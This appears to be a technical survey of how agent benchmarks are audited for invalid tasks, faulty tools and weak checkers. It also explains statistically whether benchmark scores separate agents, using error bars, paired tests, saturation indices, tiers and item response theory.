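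All near-misses are derived from the reference solution. If the reference is wrong, they show only how reliably the checker rejects small departures from a wrong answer. They also cannot show that an instruction is ambiguous.

### Checking each tool against its description

All of these tests can miss a faulty tool. In τ-bench's airline domain, the reference solution and the agent's run use the same tools, so a faulty tool can put the same mistake into both databases. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examines 34 state-changing tools from four benchmarks for such faults.

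One kind of test checks whether a tool behaves as its description says. A person or a language model reads what the agent is told about the tool and turns each claim into a condition that a program can evaluate, such as "the phone line must be active" or "the new event appears in the calendar". The program then starts a fresh environment and records its state before and after calling the tool. Some calls meet the stated preconditions and others violate them. A mismatch between the description and the change in state indicates a defect. A simplification does not count as a defect if the agent can read about it.

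The telecom domain of τ²-bench has a tool called `refuel_data`, which adds mobile data to a phone line. Its description requires the line to be active, but the code that checks this is commented out. When the program called the tool on a suspended line, the tool added 40 GB and billed the customer $80.

Replay misses the fault because none of the reference solutions uses the tool in this way. To find out whether the fault could affect a score, Bellibatlu and colleagues took the reference solutions that call the tool, which cover 1,120 of the 2,285 telecom tasks, and added steps to suspend the line before the call and resume it afterwards. All 1,120 runs passed with the faulty tool and failed once the tool enforced its own rule. The experiment shows that the checker can pass runs that depend on the fault, but it doesn't measure how often agents take such a path.

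One clear case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records. Agents use one kind of web request to read records and another to write to them. When an agent sends a write request, the software checks its format and replies that it was "accepted and executed successfully", but never changes the record. The benchmark's paper discloses this shortcut, but the agent is not told about it.

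The grader then treats the success message as evidence that the write happened, and checks the content of the request. It does not read the record back on any of the 150 tasks that call for an action. The published success rates on these tasks, from 0% to 71% across 12 models, therefore measure whether an agent composed the right request, which is a narrower skill than updating a patient's record. An agent that checked its work by reopening the record would find its entry missing, which could confuse it.

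The audit covers all 25 state-changing tools in one benchmark, AgentDojo, which tests security. At least 5 of them behave differently from their descriptions. The description of the tool that cancels calendar events says that a cancelled event will no longer appear, but the tools that list events still return it.

Contract tests are better at confirming suspected defects than at finding new ones. In the main audit, people found seven of the eight confirmed defects by reading source code, and a simple code scan found the eighth. The cancelled calendar event was the only defect that the executed test found in code nobody had suspected. When Bellibatlu and colleagues planted faults in real tools, the test caught 11 of the 44 cases it could score. It missed the others mostly because no trial call triggered the fault. All 25 flags it raised on planted faults were correct, but it also flagged two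 of five harmless cases designed to look like faults. A flag is therefore a reason to check the code, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a tool has no defects.

### Language models as auditors

Checking whether an instruction and its answer key specify the same task requires reading them side by side, because running code cannot settle the question. Language models can do this cheaply. The model is given the instruction, reference solution, checker and environment files, and it reports any contradictions along with the lines that prove them.

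Three such systems appeared in 2026. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchGuard in April. It sorts defects into four categories (instruction, reference solution, evaluation script and environment) with 14 subtypes. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) followed in May with Auto Benchmark Audit, which has three categories (instruction, environment and evaluation) and counts a wrong answer key under evaluation. COBA, the auditing part of the *AgentSuite* platform, uses fixed rules and review by a language model to find mismatches between the user's request, the tools, the expected answer and the scoring rules.

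ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had reviewed, contains a typical example of an invalid task. The instruction asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the evaluation script searches the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction fails.

Wang and colleagues compared their system with BenchGuard on this benchmark and on 50 bioinformatics tasks from BixBench, using Claude Opus 4.6 for both.

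| | BenchGuard | Auto Benchmark Audit |
|---|---|---|
| BixBench: known defects found exactly (of 24) | 13 | 15 |
| BixBench: found at least partly | 19 | 19 |
| BixBench: findings that match a known defect exactly / at least partly | 39% / 68% | 50% / 71% |
| ScienceAgentBench: known defects found exactly (of 12) | 10 | 10 |
| ScienceAgentBench: found at least partly | 11 | 11 |
| ScienceAgentBench: findings that match at least partly | 58% | 52% |

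With so few known defects, this is close to a tie. The ScienceAgentBench rows are also weak evidence of what auditors miss in general, because BenchGuard's own audits found the 12 defects, which the benchmark's developers then confirmed. The BixBench defects are a fairer test because experts had corrected those tasks independently.

The shares of matching findings can understate precision, the proportion of findings that are correct, because an unmatched finding may be a real defect that the experts overlooked. In one BixBench task, the reference solution drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models that Tu and colleagues tested flagged this defect, which the experts had missed in their revision.

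Human review of the findings themselves gives a better estimate. Wang and colleagues checked 56 findings that their system had rated as major, from 12 well-known benchmarks, and judged 73% correct and 91% at least partly correct. For COBA, *AgentSuite* reports that the results closely match those of expert reviewers.

With a strict precision of 73%, about one in four of the auditor's serious flags needs correcting or dropping. Wang and colleagues report that 25.7% of 34,285 tasks in 168 benchmarks have a major defect (20.6% among benchmarks for agents and tool use), but these figures count what the auditor flagged. If the strict precision held throughout, the true overall share would be closer to a fifth, before adding the defects that the auditor missed.

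Auditors find more defects when they can read recorded runs as well as the task files. When they had both, human reviewers confirmed 23 of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench 2, the audit found 14 of 21 defects that the maintainers had fixed independently, or 17 counting partial matches. Averaged over several benchmarks, auditors who read only the files gave a major rating to just 53% of the major defects found from the runs. Runs can show, for example, that an environment has changed since release, while leaked test files are easier to notice in the task folder.

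Auditing tasks by having models read them costs little. Tu and colleagues spent $14.38 to audit the 50 BixBench tasks with five models, or about 29 cents per task. Claude Opus 4.6 alone cost 12 cents per task. The five models found 20 of the 24 known defects exactly, compared with 13 for the best single model, but also produced 383 findings for someone to sort through. Auto Benchmark Audit probably costs more per task, because its auditor explores the files with command-line tools, whereas BenchGuard makes a single model call.

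Running a counterexample can replace some of the human sorting of suspected defects. In *Veritas*, a model read the checkers of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, and reported 723 suspected defects. A second model tried to refute each one, and 158 remained. For 70 of these, *Veritas* built a wrong or correct solution that should expose the defect and ran it through the real checker. This confirmed 36 defects and refuted two. Almost all the rest were inconclusive, because the reference solution itself did not get full marks. In one data-processing task with a confirmed defect, the checker gave full marks even when every transaction was assigned to an "unknown customer".

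The auditors have been tested least on benchmarks like τ-bench. BenchGuard excludes open-ended conversation, and Tu and colleagues leave interactive tool use to future work. Auto Benchmark Audit covers agent benchmarks, but an auditor that reads files doesn't observe what happens when a simulated user withholds a detail or misunderstands a question.

Some task generators already use a model to review tasks before accepting them. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks to diagnose agents' errors, and accepts a task only if the reference solution passes and doing nothing fails. It also inspects the checker's source code and has a separate agent look for missing requirements, leaked solutions and shortcuts. This review caught invalid tasks that had passed the do-nothing and replay tests.

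### The verifier agent in TASTE

A successful run is the most direct evidence that a task can be done. Failure is hard to interpret, though, because an agent may also fail on a valid task that is difficult. Keren and colleagues therefore give hints to the verifier agent in TASTE, their method for generating tasks. The agent receives the reference solution's calls in shuffled order with some arguments masked, such as `send_certificate(user_id=????, amount=???)`.

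The verifier is told which tools it will need, but it has to work out their order and get the missing values from the database and the simulated user. Before it starts, fixed rules confirm that the records mentioned in the task exist and that the reference calls execute. If the verifier reaches the target state, the task counts as valid. If it fails, TASTE regenerates the task, and after repeated failures it switches to a different tool sequence. Generating a task, making it harder and verifying it costs about $2.50 in total.

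To measure the verifier's accuracy, Keren and colleagues needed tasks of known validity, so they compared the τ²-Bench tasks with their corrected counterparts in τ-Bench Verified. They counted a task as valid if it was unchanged, and as invalid if an action had changed or the instruction had been heavily rewritten. They excluded tasks with only minor fixes.

| | Tasks | Invalid | Precision | Recall |
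|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Retail | 86 | 9 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

Precision is the share of accepted tasks that are valid, and Keren and colleagues conclude from it that a task that passes is "almost certainly valid". Recall is the share of valid tasks that the verifier accepts. At the reported recall, the verifier rejects between a sixth and a quarter of valid tasks, probably the harder ones.

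That conclusion depends on the share of candidates that are invalid. Few candidates in these test sets were invalid, so a verifier that accepted all of them would have had a precision of 0.84 in airline and 0.90 in retail. Newly generated tasks may be faulty more often than published ones, which would lower precision.

The retail figures make it possible to estimate by how much. Of the 77 valid tasks, a recall of 0.83 means that about 64 passed. For precision to be 0.97, about two invalid tasks must have passed as well, which is two of nine, or 22%. If s is the share of candidates that are valid, r the recall and f the share of invalid tasks that pass, then

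precision = s·r / (s·r + (1 − s)·f).

With r = 0.83 and f = 0.22, precision would be about 0.90 if 30% of candidates were invalid. If half were invalid, precision would be about 0.79, so about one in five accepted tasks would be faulty.

This calculation uses very small counts. With two passes among nine invalid tasks, a 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 3% to 60%, so the precision when half of the tasks are invalid could range from 0.58 to 0.97. The perfect precision in airline is no more certain. If 30% of invalid tasks passed in general, all eight in airline would still fail about 6% of the time.

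The labels may also be wrong. Cuadron and colleagues had found fault with 24 of the 50 airline tasks, but only eight are labeled invalid here, and none seems to have been excluded for minor fixes. The τ²-Bench release may already have included some of the repairs. If not, several of the tasks labeled valid are faulty, and the true precision in airline is below 1.0.

A successful verifier run shows that the target can be reached, but not that the instruction leads to that target and no other. If an instruction omits which credit card to use, the run could still succeed because an unmasked argument in a hint supplies the answer or the simulated user happens to choose the right card. The verifier also can't detect a checker that accepts too much, since that only makes the task easier to pass.

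### Expert review

An expert who has the instruction, the starting state, the reference solution and ideally some failed runs can notice defects of any kind. Some are obvious to a reader, such as a draft DocOps task that required the agent to edit the second slide of a one-slide presentation, which Jiang and colleagues caught in manual review.

Reviewing tasks at scale is expensive and still misses some invalid ones. According to *Veritas*, 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks to produce SWE-bench Verified. They flagged 61% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and the screening discarded 68% of the tasks. Even so, the 5.2% of tasks with weak tests got through. Weak tests are hard to find by reading because the reader has to imagine a wrong solution that would pass, while near-misses provide one.

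Experts also share assumptions with the people who write the tasks. Tu and colleagues suggest that this is why BixBench's reviewers did not object to the two dropped samples. Someone who knows why a researcher would exclude them may not notice that the instruction omits this step. Reviewers can also make unnecessary corrections. In another BixBench task, they added a requirement to give a decimal instead of a percentage, although the judge already accepted both.

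Quicker tests can save experts time by selecting what they need to review. Tu and colleagues took under an hour to review all the BixBench findings that matched no known defect, and identified five tasks that probably had further inconsistencies. Keren and colleagues made a benchmark of 278 tasks with TASTE and examined by hand the 15 that no agent had solved. They found all 15 valid and attributed the failures to the agents. This is good evidence against impossible tasks in the set, but the review would have missed tasks with lenient checkers, because agents would have solved them.

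## Measuring whether a benchmark separates agents

The 15 tasks that no agent solved in Keren and colleagues' benchmark were all valid, but they did not help rank the agents because every agent failed them. Establishing whether a benchmark separates agents requires comparing the gaps between several agents' results with the gaps that chance alone would produce. Reading the tasks or looking at the average score cannot establish this.

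### A low score is not separation

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an agent must discover the rules and the goal by playing. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The games were so hard for both models that the scores were almost useless for deciding which was better.

Making a benchmark harder can make its ranking worse. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests with continuous scores, so researchers can grade the same runs against a low or a high passing score. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports this comparison for 46 models released by the end of 2025. When a run had to match the contest winner to pass, 89% of the models scored zero on every problem, and the resulting order had a correlation of only 0.43 with the models'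 contest ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. When a run had to match the median human contestant, the correlation was 0.89.

A mid-range average score doesn't guarantee that a benchmark separates agents either. If every agent passes the same half of the tasks, they all score 50%. Only tasks on which agents get different results can help rank them.

### The error in a score and in a gap

Suppose an agent has probability p of passing a task drawn at random. Its result is 1 or 0, with variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the pass rate is

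SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured pass rate. If an agent passes half of 50 tasks, the standard error is 7 points and the interval runs from 36% to 64%. With 500 tasks, the standard error falls to 2.2 points. The standard error formula is unreliable when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. For an agent that fails all 50 tasks, it gives an error of zero, although the agent's true pass rate could be as high as 6%.

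*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) justifies this calculation by treating the tasks as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool. Benchmark developers don't choose tasks at random, but people usually read a score as a prediction about similar tasks, which requires an assumption like this one.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Agent benchmarks that repeat procedures raise the same concern. The 50 airline tasks of τ-Bench Verified share 30 tool sequences, so they probably provide less information than 50 unrelated tasks would.

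For two agents run on different tasks, the variances add, and the standard error of the gap is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Usually, though, both agents attempt the same tasks and tend to find the same ones hard. Comparing them task by task removes this shared variation. On each task, the difference is +1 if only agent A passes, −1 if only agent B passes, and 0 if they get the same result. Let b be the share of tasks that only A passes and c the share that only B passes. The gap is then d = b − c, the average squared difference is b + c, and the standard error is

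SE_gap = √((b + c − d²) / n).

In an invented example, agents A and B attempt the same 100 tasks. Both pass 46, only A passes 19, only B passes 14, and both fail 21, so A scores 65% and B 60%. The standard error of the gap is 6.8 points ignoring the pairing and 5.7 points using it, so A's five-point lead is smaller than either. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired pass/fail results, uses only the 33 tasks on which the agents differ. If the agents were equally good, each of those tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 19 to 14 would occur about half the time.

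*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that the error in a paired comparison depends on both agents, so a leaderboard generally can't give each agent a single error bar that works for every comparison. Two agents with overlapping error bars may still differ clearly in a task-by-task comparison.

### How many tasks a gap requires

Researchers planning a comparison usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The true gap must then be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), which gives

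n = 7.85 × (b + c − d²) / d².

Comparing the invented agents takes 1,028 tasks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) works through the same scores and finds that common planning tools can lead to too low a number. Some calculators return the number of tasks for two separate samples, which users may be tempted to multiply by one minus the correlation between the agents' results. With three of the five tools and formulas examined, this gives 515 tasks, about half the number needed.

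The table applies the formula to several benchmark sizes, assuming one run per task and two agents whose results differ on a third of the tasks.

| Number of tasks | Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 50 (τ-bench airline) | 21 points |
| 89 (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 16 points |
| 114 (τ²-Bench telecom) | 15 points |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 7 points |
| 1,028 | 5 points |

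GPT-5's 20-point lead over Qwen3 on the corrected airline tasks is therefore close to the smallest that single runs on 50 tasks could reliably detect. A smaller gap is detectable when the two agents' results differ on fewer tasks. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a paired comparison typically needed less than half as many tasks as an unpaired one.

Repeated runs also reduce the error, but they cannot remove the part due to the choice of tasks. In Miller's example of a benchmark whose tasks have pass probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, luck within runs accounts for two thirds of the variance in a score, and the choice of tasks for the other third. Running each task four times therefore halves the variance. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 tasks, going from one run per task to ten lowers the detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Running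 1,980 different tasks once each would lower it much further.

### The saturation index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a single number for how tightly the leaders cluster. It uses the scores of the first and fifth models, s₁ and s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m)

S = exp(−R²).

R is the gap divided by its unpaired standard error, and m is an effective number of tasks. S equals 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

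By default, m is the square root of the number of tasks. Using the full count would give benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items such small standard errors that these benchmarks would hardly ever appear saturated. The choice also has a large effect on small benchmarks. Suppose the first model scores 0.94 and the fifth 0.82 on 50 tasks. With m = √50 ≈ 7.1, the standard error is 0.170, R is 0.71 and S is about 0.61, which counts as moderate saturation. With m = 50, the standard error is 0.064, R is 1.88 and S is about 0.03, which counts as low saturation.

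Even when S is as low as 0.03, the benchmark does not separate the first and fifth models at the usual 95% level, at least in an unpaired comparison. The gap between them becomes significant when R reaches 1.96, where S is about 0.02.

The choice of m also changes the result on real leaderboards. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top five agents on SWE-bench Verified scored between 76.4% and 78.8% at the end of 2025. With 500 tasks, S is 0.96 when m comes from the default formula and 0.44 when m is the full count. Akhtar and colleagues found that the order of benchmarks across their whole sample stayed much the same under different settings (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92), but the labels were much less stable. Only 18% of benchmarks kept the same label when m became the full count, and 48% did when the third model replaced the fifth.

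Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation. In both, the top models are statistically indistinguishable, but a saturated benchmark also has scores near its ceiling. A stagnant benchmark may separate models again once they improve. The index S doesn't distinguish the two, so anyone using it also has to look at the scores. The index measures only how closely the top scores cluster, and Akhtar and colleagues estimate the ceiling from the best observed score, so the leaders are always near it. Five models tied at 1% would get the same S as five tied at 99%.

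Of the 60 text-based benchmarks examined, 29 had high or very high saturation. The proportion was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks with more test items were less saturated, though this is partly a result of the formula, in which a larger m makes R larger. Expert-written benchmarks seemed less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. There was no clear difference between benchmarks with open-ended answers and those with multiple choice.

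Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference either, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. The evidence is thin because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Secrecy may therefore still have some effect, although the result is a reason not to rely on it.

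### Tiers instead of ranks

Grouping agents into statistical tiers implies less than giving them numbered ranks, which suggests that each agent is better than the next. To form the tiers, the analyst goes down the ranking and compares each agent with the leader of the current tier on the same tasks. The first agent that is significantly worse becomes the leader of a new tier.

Agents share a tier when the data can't statistically distinguish them from the tier's leader, so they may still differ in ability. An agent at the bottom of one tier may also be indistinguishable from the leader of the next. Ten equally good agents form 45 pairs, and at the 5% level about two of those pairs would appear different by chance. Dong and colleagues allow for this by repeatedly shuffling the agents' results within each task to learn how large a difference chance can produce, which keeps the risk of any false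 split at about 5%.

They applied the method to the top ten agents on three leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, the ten agents scored within 3.6 points of one another and formed one tier. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed one tier. On OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, the top two agents formed a tier above the rest, though only seven of the ten had released results for each task. On all three leaderboards, no agent differed significantly from the one ranked directly below it.

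The single tier on SWE-bench Verified is somewhat fragile. When Dong and colleagues resampled the tasks, 59% of the samples gave two tiers. But their test isn't especially weak, since it has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points and put ten real entries spaced 5.7 points apart into ten tiers. The largest gap between neighbours in the current top ten is 1.4 points. In September 2024, the top ten spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers.

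Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, looked at which tasks the leading agents solve. They used the published verdicts for 134 SWE-bench Verified submissions from 2023 to 2025. The top two agents each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. As the comparison narrows towards the top, fewer tasks have different results for different agents:

| Agents compared | All solve | None solves | Results differ |
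|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 |
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |

Only 164 of the benchmark's tasks separate the top ten agents, because all ten solve another 285 and none solves another 51. Broken tasks are probably not the main reason that those 336 tasks don't separate the agents. Before any of these agents existed, human annotators estimated how long each task would take, and they put 49% of the 285 universally solved tasks at under 15 minutes, compared with 14% of the 51 unsolved ones.

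The leading agents also solve nearly the same tasks. In a typical pair among the 16 best, the stronger agent solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. If the agents' successes were unrelated, the figure would be about 77%. Among the top 30, none of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the ranking differed significantly. By comparison, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly on the original SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and scores ranging from 0.2% to 52.6%.

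Deleting the tasks that the leaders all solve or all fail widens the spread of scores but does not make the agents easier to separate, because McNemar's test already ignores tasks on which two agents have identical results. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that distinguish the top twenty, the spread grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no neighbouring pair was separable.

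Adding more tasks of the same kind would help very slowly. Liu and colleagues estimate that it would take about 26,000 tasks to find a significant difference between a typical pair of agents ranked next to each other in the top group. The number needed depends on how one-sided the disagreements are. If two agents differ on 11% of tasks and one of them wins 60% of those, about 900 tasks are enough. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest accepting new tasks according to whether they add one-sided disagreement among the leaders.

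Tiers depend on the rule used to draw them as well as on the data. Liu and colleagues' top thirty split into tiers of 8, 12 and 10 without a correction for multiple comparisons, and into tiers of 19 and 11 with one. Dong and colleagues' method puts 23 of the top thirty in the first tier. Both teams found that neighbours in the ranking are tied, but they worked from the same public verdicts, so their agreement is a check on the method rather than independent evidence.

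Each entry in the ranking also combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop, so the ranking doesn't compare models alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 tasks. That difference of almost 30 percentage points is more than three times the spread of the entire top thirty.

### What stronger tests change

All these calculations assume that the checker's verdicts are correct, but many of its verdicts on SWE-bench Verified are wrong. To strengthen the benchmark's tests, Yu and colleagues had a language model write tests for code that the original tests never ran. They then had it write plausible but wrong patches, so that they could add tests to reject them. One task is to change how the Django web framework passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so a correct patch converts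 the password to text first. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, and 25 wrong patches passed.

The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top thirty agents. They exposed at least one wrong patch on half of the 500 tasks, whereas an earlier set of additional tests, *UTBoost* (2025), did so on 2%. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

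On 53 tasks, new tests were too strict because they required details specific to the reference patch, and Yu and colleagues corrected them by hand. If the tests for those tasks are not strengthened, the average score still drops by 11.2 points, compared with 14.6 otherwise, so the main finding doesn't depend on the corrections.

Yu and colleagues interpret the new ranking under stronger tests as a sign that the old one misrepresented the agents' abilities. Dong and colleagues give good reason to doubt that the new order of neighbouring agents is any better. They calculate that the stronger tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2%. Correcting the verdicts reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose scores had differed, but deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight. The former leader is now 3.2 points behind the new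 one, a gap well below what 500 tasks can reliably resolve.

The correction did improve separation at a coarser level, by revealing a leading group that the weak tests had not distinguished. The first tier of the top thirty shrank from 23 agents to five. Among the 18 agents that dropped out, however, only one of 153 pairs was separable.

*UTBoost* shows that small corrections to scores can swap agents with adjacent ranks. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of about 300 tasks, its corrections swapped the 30th and 31st agents, whose original scores of 23.67% and 23.00% were two tasks apart.

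A harder benchmark can have tests as weak as those of an easier one. The best agent solved only 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult successor to SWE-bench. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of these tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

### Difficulty and discrimination of single tasks

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the ability of each agent and the difficulty of each task from one table of results. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, an agent with ability θ passes a task of difficulty b with probability

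P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%. The difficulty estimate takes into account which agents failed a task as well as how many, which helps when agents have attempted different tasks.

The two-parameter model multiplies θ − b by a discrimination value, a. When a is high, the chance of success, P, rises steeply near the task's difficulty, so the task sharply separates agents just above that level from those just below. Success depends little on ability if a is low. A task contributes a²P(1 − P) to the information about an agent, and the standard error of the agent's estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total. The contribution is greatest at P = 50% and about 13 times smaller at P = 2%,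 so tasks that nearly every agent fails are poor at ranking agents.

Liu and colleagues fitted this model to the 134 submissions on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark provided 2.3 times as much information about a middling agent as about one in the top ten. Tasks on which the top ten all had the same result had a higher average discrimination (2.52) than tasks that still distinguished them (1.82), because the former had been very good at separating the weak agents of 2023 from the strong ones of 2025. A task's discrimination measures how well it separates agents across the whole population in the fit, so it can be misleading about the few at the top.

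*CWE-bench* (2026) applies the Rasch model to 250 software-security tasks, each of which every agent attempted four times. In the fitted model, 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) are above the strongest agent's ability, meaning that the agent would pass each of them less than half the time. This count is a useful measure of how much room for improvement remains, which an average score alone can't show, since a 60% average could come from many tasks of moderate difficulty or from a mix of trivial and impossible ones.

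Task difficulties can also cluster and leave gaps. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates difficulties for 25 benchmarks and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. On SWE-bench-Mini, a 50-task selection, the widest gap between tasks covered 15% of the scale, and the five widest together covered 47%. On GAIA, which has 165 tasks for general assistants, the figures were 5% and 22%. The paper proves that if an agent improves only within such a gap, repeated runs may never reveal the improvement. This is a worst case. It is also an odd one under the Rasch model used to place the tasks on the scale, because in that model greater ability raises the chance of success on every task.

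An estimated difficulty describes the results without explaining them. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) notes that it can reflect a task's feasibility, the strictness of its checker, and noise. A task with a wrong answer key may look like the hardest in the set. Discrimination could help expose such tasks, because strong agents would do no better on them than weak ones, as happened with the ambiguous airline policy. But Liu and colleagues restricted discrimination to positive values, so their fit couldn't identify tasks on which stronger agents do worse.

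### Requiring separation before release

Developers can test for separation while they build a benchmark. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that turns a team's past code changes into tasks and runs models of known relative strength on them. The system accepts a benchmark only if each clearly stronger model leads each weaker one by at least five percentage points and all pass rates lie between 10% and 85%. For one team, Claude Opus 4.7 and the weaker Sonnet 4.6 initially passed 70% and 68% of tasks. After the system switched to larger code changes, they passed 67% and 59%.

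Shahidi and colleagues use a fixed margin because benchmarks of about 100 tasks rarely pass a significance test. A small set can fail to meet even this margin. This happened when they ran newer tasks from the same team, and some pairs of models had different results on only three or seven of 52 tasks.

Choosing tasks until the expected order appears is circular. To check for this problem, Shahidi and colleagues drew new tasks for five teams and compared models that had played no part in the selection. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of 552 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5% (p = 0.004). The individual teams' sets were too small to establish this difference, and GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 on one of them. Shuffled results from interchangeable models met the acceptance rule in at most 0.22% of single attempts, so chance alone would rarely produce an acceptable benchmark.

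*EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) judges benchmarks built by AI agents partly by their spread, which is the standard deviation of the models' scores relative to the standard deviation on an established benchmark. It also checks how often the two benchmarks agree on which of two models is better. The second measure is important because a larger spread doesn't always separate more models. Liu and colleagues doubled the spread on SWE-bench Verified without separating any more pairs of models ranked next to each other.

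### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

Buntz (2026) reports in the trade publication *Research & Development World* that when ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, every leading system scored below 1%, with Opus 4.6 first at 0.50%. By Akhtar and colleagues' definition, the benchmark was stagnant because the top models' scores were close together and far from the maximum.

By August, models had improved enough that their ranking was worth debating. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over the test setup. OpenAI's result relied on its latest API and two extra settings. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out software made specifically for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer.

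In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. The model scored 99.9% with an adapter that also preserves its hidden reasoning between calls. Four months earlier, the best OpenAI model had scored 0.43%.

With the adapter, a stronger model could beat GPT-6 Astra's score by at most 0.1 points, so the games can no longer rank models better than GPT-6 Astra on that setup. On the standard setup, a stronger model could still lead by up to 37 points.

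## Restoring separation with harder tasks or finer scores

When the best agents all score near the maximum on a benchmark, its developers can make the tasks harder or score them more finely. Most choose harder tasks. Harder tasks separate the agents again only if some agents lose more points than others. A lower average score isn't enough to show this, because every agent could have lost the same number of points.

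### Longer procedures and more writes

Structural difficulty comes from the gold tool sequence, and Keren and colleagues examined two of its features: its length and its mix of reads and writes. For each feature, they set aside the tasks near the average and compared the rest. In all three domains, agents scored 13 to 20 points lower on tasks with long sequences than on those with short ones. In airline and retail, they scored 16 to 31 points lower on write-heavy tasks than on read-heavy ones. Telecom tasks couldn't be compared this way because their reference solutions list only writes.

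Keren and colleagues conclude that length and write share can be used to control difficulty. But they compared different tasks, so other differences between them may also matter. For example, when TASTE makes a task harder, it plans two or three tricks for a sequence of three to five calls and five to seven for a sequence of eleven or more, with at least one trick for every write. Long and write-heavy tasks therefore also tend to have more difficult customers.

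The share of write calls also can't explain why τ^c-Bench, the 278-task benchmark made with TASTE, is harder than the tasks it extends. In the airline domain, the ratio of writes to other calls fell from 0.53 to 0.31, while the average sequence grew from 2.8 to 11.4 calls.

Length is only a rough guide to structural difficulty. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026) tests workflows of eight operations and varies how the operations depend on each other. There are 40,320 valid orders if no operation depends on another, but only one if each depends on the one before. The length of the longest dependency chain doesn't determine difficulty either. That length is two when the operations form four separate pairs, with one operation in each pair depending on the other, and also when four operations must all finish before the other four can start. A program that picks the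 order at random succeeds once in 16 attempts in the first case and once in 70 in the second.

Difficulty also depends on the agent. A program that can check only a few options fails when the list is long, but one that looks up the answer in an index does not. Anand and colleagues got these results from simple programs that they had deliberately limited. The small language model they ran completed none of its 256 tasks, so the study can't show how much each feature matters to a frontier agent.

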